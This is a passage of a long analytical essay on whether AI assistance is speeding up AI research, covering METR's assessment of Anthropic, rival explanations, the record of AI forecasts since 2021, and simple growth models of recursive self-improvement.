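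Readers have to take the 80% figure on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow progress. Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, but it published its criticism anyway, which counts in its favour.

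The cause of the speed-up matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic meets the threshold if overall progress runs at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI's work on AI research is a plausible reason. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has.

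### One large step or a steeper slope

Part of the speed-up may be a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from a tier above Anthropic's Opus models, scored far higher than its predecessors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a single step at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the results if only the public models are counted. He argues that it cannot explain the internal models on METR's graph, which continue upwards too steeply.

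A step and a steeper slope can also occur together. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. Researchers need time to benefit from a new model, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, which raised the ratio to 1.69. The error bars are wide enough to allow all of these fits.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than its trend would imply, in which case progress would slow again as compute returned to trend. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for the benchmarks in its own index, which would inflate its scores there. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is evidence against the compute explanation. METR also lists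 overfitting to benchmarks among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

### One doubling for each company

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation, arguing that the steeper ECI trend of 2024 was OpenAI's trend. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and for a while it set most of the records. Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled and Anthropic caught up.

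So OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace once. The industry's record scores have not sped up twice, which would have made progress four times as fast as before 2024. Commentators credited OpenAI's doubling to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nobody credited it to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Since Anthropic's doubling looks much the same, nostalgebraist asks why it should have a different cause.

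This explanation is simple, and we know its cause can have a large effect, since OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. The explanation also predicts METR's lower figure for all developers, because adding companies that had already sped up would dilute Anthropic's change. METR's finding about compute doesn't refute it, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster.

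The dates fit nostalgebraist's account less well. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch counts as a reasoning model, in February 2025, about eight months before the start of the speed-up that METR measured. The model scored 142, more than 7 points above its predecessor from four months earlier, but no lasting doubling of the pace followed that spring. The account works only if the change came from large-scale training for reasoning, and Anthropic reached that scale well after its first reasoning model. This is plausible, but outsiders don't know when Anthropic reached that scale.

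METR had already conceded in its report that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favoured a non-AI factor, whose name Anthropic redacted. Cotra's summary is that the speed-up may have begun for a mixture of reasons, but AI is probably the main reason progress is still fast. Nostalgebraist's explanation is therefore strongest on how the speed-up began, while METR's 80% is about what was sustaining it a year later.

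OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, by Cotra and Denain's fit. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the first explanation to rule out is an ordinary one, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research to a large reserve of compute all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

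Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note of 5 December, which found no matching break at that time in two capability scales, the ECI and METR's own index. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which both indexes let them use freely, and that OpenAI's models have varied in the balance between that skill and low loss. If better AI assistance were speeding up all of AI research, one would expect the trends in loss and capability to change at roughly similar times. They didn't, which is some evidence for separate causes at separate companies, but the evidence is weak because an improvement in pretraining takes longer to reach a finished model than an improvement in later training.

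### How much research the agents do

Companies' accounts of their own work show that AI does a large share of it, but they differ on whether this speeds up progress. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

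An agent can complete some tasks without speeding up research much, because a person still has to check the results and redo the failures. Suppose each task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. With a 23% success rate, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours of human time, so the work goes only 7% faster. With a 46% success rate, it takes 2.1 hours and the work goes 42% faster. These times are invented, but they show how agents could go from barely useful to very useful within months while their success rate only doubled. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, which reduces the effect on overall progress.

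According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited an above-trend score for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report deserves more weight because it refers to a measurement, unless he meant gains made after it.

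Output figures can be much larger than the actual speed-up. Engineers at Anthropic contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's staff survey because of its small sample, its framing, and the poor calibration of people's answers to such questions. A large speed-up for individual researchers is at least compatible with a doubling of overall progress, which by Cotra's calculation would require an individual speed-up several times larger.

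The scales may also be a poor measure of ability at work that is hard to grade. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that models' time horizons are far longer on benchmarks than in real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on the tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

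Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, so this result implies a limit on what AI can currently contribute. It fits METR's finding at Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers there described "signs of life". A large speed-up is still possible, because much research time goes into coding and running experiments, which agents can do while people supply the judgement.

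### Telling the explanations apart

AI-driven research and large-scale reasoning training both fit the record so far, but they predict different things.

| Observation | If AI research assistance is the main cause | If reasoning training is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sped up in 2024 | Speed up again as their agents improve | Keep roughly the same pace |
| Date of each company's speed-up | Follows heavy use of capable agents | Follows large-scale reinforcement learning |
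| Anthropic's pace from now on | Probably keeps rising | Levels off or falls |

OpenAI is the natural test of the first row because it had its reasoning speed-up in 2024 and also has strong agents. Each rate below is the rise in a company's best public ECI score divided by the time it took. The earlier period starts in February 2024 for Anthropic and in September 2024 for OpenAI, when its first reasoning models came out. It ends around the start of October 2025 for both.

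| Company | Earlier period | From then to its best score | From then to mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 points a year | 22 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 13 points a year | 21 | 13 |

OpenAI's progress sped up again almost as much as Anthropic's if one measures up to OpenAI's best score, from April 2026. It didn't speed up at all if one measures up to mid-August, by which time no newer OpenAI model in the data had beaten that score. Each score is also uncertain by 2 or 3 points, which can change a rate over so short a period by several points a year. The public scores aren't yet enough to choose between the explanations, but another year of them might be.

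Timing would be more useful evidence if the companies published the relevant data. Monthly figures for the compute Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, for example, would show whether its pace of progress changed when that compute increased. METR's team saw data on training compute for the different stages, but its published report doesn't say how much each stage sped up or how much of that was due to AI. The effect of agents would be harder to date because researchers first have to learn to use a new model well, and their improvements then appear in a later model, which could be months afterward. Hiring further complicates the comparison. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor.

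Anthropic's future pace is the easiest evidence to watch. Reinforcement learning compute can grow very quickly while it is a small part of the total budget, but its share can't keep doubling, so *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That slowdown would support nostalgebraist's view, although AI-assisted research could also slow down if experiments ran short of compute. If progress keeps accelerating after the share stops growing, that would be much better evidence for METR's view.

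A company could also run an experiment to measure directly how AI assistance affects research. It could give some research teams its newest agents several months before others, with the same compute for each, and compare how much their improvements reduced the cost of training. This would avoid relying on a benchmark index or the researchers' own estimates, but withholding the best tools from half its researchers would put the company at a disadvantage against its competitors.

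## What surprises have done to forecasts, and what they should do

Since 2021, several groups have published numerical forecasts of AI progress for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, but their worst errors were underestimates, especially in mathematics.

### Underestimates

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the following four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. One benchmark was MATH, the group's own set of competition problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The professional forecasters who entered expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that a Google model scored 50.3%, a gain more than seven times as large as they had forecast.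 The best MMLU score was also higher than forecast, at 68% rather than 57%, while the best score on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures was somewhat lower than forecast.

The contest's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have landed above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that a model would pass 50.3% by 2026, and one did so in 2022.

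Two details make the error look less serious. Google published its result on the day the question closed, so a delay of one day would have made the forecasters look much better. Hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH in 2021, so the early scores were a poor guide to later ones. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

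Forecasters also did badly at predicting AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made it the subject of the only bet in their argument about takeoff. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, records their odds that an AI would win gold by 2025. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a panel of experts and a panel of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

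| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Surprise at the result, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |

The last column is −log₂ of the probability, the same measure of surprise that developers use for a model's predictions. Yudkowsky's was one bit lower than Christiano's because he had given the event twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's would have been lower by only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. So the wager provided some evidence for Yudkowsky, but not much. Both men thought gold unlikely, and Christiano said that neither had thought about the question very carefully.

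The panels were pessimistic about some technologies but too optimistic about carbon removal. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters expected that by 2024 machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

### Overestimates

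At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, something like a time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by August, driven by a large increase in reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that developers had scaled up as expected but he had seen no very large jumps. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, but a one-off gain from OpenAI's o3 could account for the difference. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his probability for 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

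Greenblatt then expected horizons to double about every 170 days and to reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. That trend implies a horizon of roughly 5 hours in early 2026. METR's rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 12 hours. His forecast, which corrected an earlier overestimate, had probably proved too low within six months.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was also too fast at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in.

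One-year forecasts on benchmarks that models can already partly solve have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
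| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because o3 had already raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time people were answering. The revenue result is more interesting, because even some of the most enthusiastic forecasters expected only about half of what the companies were earning by the end of the year.

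### Open problems in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof by the next day.

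Almost no published forecast was close to predicting the Navier–Stokes result. In August and September 2025, experts on the LEAP (2025) panel gave a median 20.4% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. Superforecasters gave a median of 20.5%. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked when an AI would solve one on its own. The median forecast from a small group was December 2033 in January 2025. By June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, it had moved two years later.

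Another Metaculus forecast, for the Riemann hypothesis itself, stood at 2035 only days before the announcement. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier, though this comes second-hand from a post on X. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and calling any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

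Some people did better. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 70% chance that at least four of the seven problems would be solved by 2040, and less than a year later at least three had been. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. His estimate was off by about two months, although a competitor solved one first.

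A forecast can also be right under the rules of its question and still mislead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. His 2% was a good forecast and will probably score well, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as an estimate of what AI could do by 2027. His 40% for 2030 was about double the panel's median, largely because he took Hassabis's remark seriously.

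### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in public more often than most. Its *AI 2027* scenario had AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland, one of the writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. The project then moved its dates later, and afterwards moved them earlier again.

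| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the writers think 2027 likely |

The rows use two different milestones, so they do not form a single series. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI for programming. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would sooner rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

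On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had hardly changed. They had added two indicators, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's help with research alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. They moved their forecast dates to 2027, and their individual estimates of the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

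Part of this revision does not depend on knowing what went wrong. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent rate, with no further speed-up from automation. The rest is less certain because it depends heavily on two estimates of the recent past. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median moved earlier, to February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, it moved later again. METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also looked for the reason their model had failed and reached no strong conclusion, so the model is a poor basis for a median precise to the month.

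### A shifted centre or a wider spread

A forecast has a centre, such as a median date, and a spread, which is the range of outcomes the forecaster takes seriously. People usually respond to a surprise by moving the centre. Whether this is the right response depends on what they know about the cause of the surprise.

Suppose a benchmark score has risen by 4 points a year and now stands at 18. Everyone expects 22 next year, give or take a couple of points, but it reaches 34. Here are three possible causes and what each implies for the year after.

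| Cause of the surprise | Score a year later | Change from 34 |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump, after which the old rate returns | 38 | +4 |
| A lasting change of pace, to 16 points a year | 50 | +16 |
| Leaked questions, which a clean test then removes | 26 | −8 |

A forecaster who knows the cause can pick a row and keep a narrow range. One who doesn't know the cause and gives each row a one-third probability should expect 38, a gain of 4 points. That matches the old rate, but the plausible range now runs from 26 to 50. If the lasting change gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the expected gain rises to 7 points and the range is still wide. A single unexplained surprise should therefore move the expected pace somewhat and widen the spread a lot. Christiano had said in advance that losing his bet would suggest his "error bars are too narrow".

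But if results keep coming in above a forecaster's central estimates, those estimates are too low, whatever the cause. The record for AI and mathematics since 2021 looks like this.

A surprise may also be better evidence about the task than about the machine. Häggström mentions the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people had thought. Nate Soares, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, accepted the point, but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier to find than expected too. His reply is a fair reason to widen the range of forecasts for such algorithms, though it gives little support for any particular date.

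Traders seem to have overreacted to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the market probability of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the rise an overreaction. He thought the market's 16% for a verified answer within 37 days was too high and its odds for 2029 and later were too low. If he is right, traders moved the expected date earlier when they should have spread the probability over more years.

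### Experts close to a breakthrough

Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for expecting surprises in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. A fire alarm alerts everyone in a building at the same time that they should leave, and he argued that AGI would have no equivalent signal. Even people about to make a breakthrough may think it is far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought it about 90% likely that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was running one. Yudkowsky argued that a technology feels distant to the people working on it until they are very close, so the feeling is no evidence that it is distant.

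The events of 2026 fit this well, and Tao's 2050 forecast is the obvious example. But the argument doesn't help predict when a breakthrough will happen. Suppose experts call a breakthrough "decades away" nine times in ten, whether it is really two years off or fifty. Their saying so is then no evidence of when it will come, and someone who gave it a 10% chance of coming within five years should still give it 10%. Expecting it sooner would require a sign that appears more often when a breakthrough is near. Yudkowsky accepted that such forecasts are not always followed by a breakthrough two years later. His examples are also all inventions that arrived, so they leave out technologies such as fusion power that have taken longer than experts expected.

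By 1942 Fermi could predict when his nuclear pile would become critical, because he had a theory and measurements to put into it. If AI developers have no comparable theory, they may never be able to predict sudden capability gains.

Forecasters can still assign probabilities to advances they don't understand. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating from current abilities works for tasks that AI can already partly do, but not for those it can't do at all. He notes that a 2016 table of AI's important abilities didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. For tasks beyond current systems, he asks how much computation people might need to discover a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. His range runs from what developers had already used, at most about 10^30 operations, to 10^45, his upper limit on what evolution could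 have used. He treats each of these 15 factors of ten as equally likely to contain the answer. If developers use a thousand times more computation by 2030, they cover three of the 15, which gives a 20% probability. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. The equal weighting is an assumption, but it gives a modest probability of success soon and a long tail of later dates, as a forecast made in ignorance should.

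### A model of the rate of jumps

A forecaster who can't explain past jumps can still count them. Suppose large jumps arrive independently at an unknown constant rate of λ a year. Before looking at the record, the forecaster gives λ a Gamma(1,1) distribution. Its density is e^−λ, so it has a mean of one jump a year and favours low rates. The forecaster then updates it by adding the number of jumps to the first parameter and the number of years to the second. Three jumps in four years give Gamma(4,5), with a mean of 4/5, or 0.8 jumps a year.

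At a known rate λ, the chance of a year without jumps is e^−λ. Averaged over Gamma(4,5), this chance is (5/6)^4, or 48%, which leaves a 52% chance of at least one jump in the next year. The rate remains very uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 0.27 to 1.55 jumps per year, or from about one jump every four years to three every two years.

The 52% is only as good as the count that goes into it, and small changes move it a long way.

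| Assumption | Mean jumps a year | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|
| Three jumps in four years | 0.8 | 52% |
| The three had one shared cause and count as one | 0.4 | 31% |
| Four quiet years came before the first jump | 0.44 | 34% |
| The prior expects one jump a decade, Gamma(1,10) | 0.29 | 24% |

Hindsight inflates the estimated rate of jumps, because people decide what counts as a jump after seeing it and tend to start counting just before the first one, which leaves out the quiet years before it. In these examples, the choice of prior makes the largest difference. The record of other technologies would suggest a far lower rate, though AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least a decade of progress.

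Counting surprises also overstates their number when several share a cause. Better training on problems with checkable answers may explain the olympiad gold, the Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof, which would otherwise count as three separate surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave four AI results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, and all four happened. If the results were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 32,000. But they all depended on language models improving quickly, so a single mistake may have affected all four forecasts.

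The rate of jumps may also change. The model uses only the total, so it gives the same 52% whether all three jumps came in the first of the four years or in the last. Most people would want to treat those two records very differently. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the older years are a poor guide, but the model weights all years equally.

### Forecasting without an explanation

The easiest improvement is to give ranges with probabilities. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They find all four plausible and decline to assign probabilities. A government can test its plans against each future, but almost anything that happens by 2030 will fit one of them, so nobody will be able to tell whether the paper was right. The Metaculus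 forecast for a Millennium Problem did better because it included probabilities. Its median of 2035 looks badly wrong now, but it also gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, and a reader who planned for that possibility would have been less shocked in September.

Using several indicators helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues rests on five simple models as well as their main one, and most of these point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the models draw on recent figures from Anthropic, including its staff's reports of their own productivity, and an error in those figures would shift all of those forecasts together. Revenue is a better cross-check because customers' spending doesn't depend on how a company scores its AI models, though it can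 also boom for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

It also helps forecasters to say beforehand what would change their minds, and by how much. Christiano wrote in 2022 that an olympiad gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that a silver medal would change neither. This left him less room to explain the result away in 2025, or to panic about it. Greenblatt's 2025 post also contains a usable trigger for updating. He gave about 25% to AI completing month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and calculated that horizons would have to double every 96 days to get there. METR's first update of 2026 already put the doubling time at around 105 days, though for tasks that models complete half the time.

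Last, forecasters should score their forecasts against a simple baseline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the 38 questions were about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it didn't clearly beat the algorithm either. After the first MATH result, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following year, as he describes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

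Forecasters' accuracy over a few years is not enough to tell us whom to trust about the longer run. In the same tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks of the coming century. In Epoch's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected them later.

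## The arithmetic of runaway growth when AI does AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that was better than any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Now that AI seems to be speeding up AI research, the question has become how fast AI would improve this way.

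Good was too confident that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, that successor designs one that is 5 points better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its maker, but none is ever more than 20 points better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same objection to Good, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something other than intelligence.

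### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones in 1995. Applied to AI software, it reads:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*m*

*A* is the level of software. When *A* doubles, a developer can get the same result with half the compute. The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent *m* is the return to effort. If *m* is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed, but if *m* is 0.5 it gives only 1.41 times the speed, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* is how fast ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

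growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*m* / *A*^*b*

If *b* is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time software doubles. AI companies have avoided that slowdown by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*m*−*b*). If *m* − *b* is 0.5, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.41, and the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If *m* − *b* is −0.5, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long. Here is how long each doubling takes, in months, if the first takes a year:

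| Doubling | *m* − *b* = 0.5 | *m* − *b* = 0 | *m* − *b* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 12 | 272 |

When *m* − *b* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4, times as long as the first. Software would become infinitely good after 41 months.

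That infinity marks the limit of the equation rather than a real event. The ninth doubling would take about three weeks and the twentieth about 12 hours, but training a single large model takes weeks or months. The exponents wouldn't stay constant either, since a program that already uses half of a chip's top speed can only get twice as fast. The hyperbola that fitted the growth of Victorian warships also had to stop fitting by the late 1860s, when it reached infinity. The equation does support the weaker claim that progress could keep getting faster until something the equation leaves out limits it. That could still be a very large change, since ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

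### Working backwards from a doubled pace

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In November 2026, Cotra calculated how much AI would have to speed up the company's researchers to cause this increase.

Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speed-up must come from better methods. If methods used to supply half of the progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, since compute would still add half of the old rate and methods would add one and a half times the old rate. If methods used to supply two-thirds, improving 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

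Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The result is sensitive to the exponent on labour, which is 1/2 here.

| Weight of labour | Labour needed for methods to improve 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times as fast |
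|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One-half | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times. The size of this increase depends on how far AI has already pushed software ahead of its old path. Suppose software would normally triple in a year and effort has to grow as fast as software to keep the pace steady. If AI has put software three months ahead, software is 1.32 times better than it would have been, so effort must be 1.32 times greater and labour 1.32², or 1.7, times greater. The range of 4 to 9 becomes 7 to 16, which includes Cotra's figure. If the lead is six months, the range becomes 12 to 27.

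Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of labour to every researcher getting ten days of work done each day. Hiring ten times as many staff would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way. Her figure is close to the 12 times in Anthropic's informal staff polls, though those are weak evidence. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that making labour 4 times faster would make progress 1.75 times faster. Cotra's method gives 1.5 to 1.67 for the same gain. The two results roughly agree, but they are not independent, because Greenblatt helped with Cotra's modelling. He guessed, with low confidence, that Claude Mythos Preview had actually made labour only about 1.55 times faster.

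The weakest assumption may be that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If compute rises with labour, each only has to triple for methods to improve three times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then fall from METR's 80% to under half. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the speed-up, but experiment compute is separate. Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and figures on how much Anthropic actually used would settle the matter.

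### Estimating the return to research

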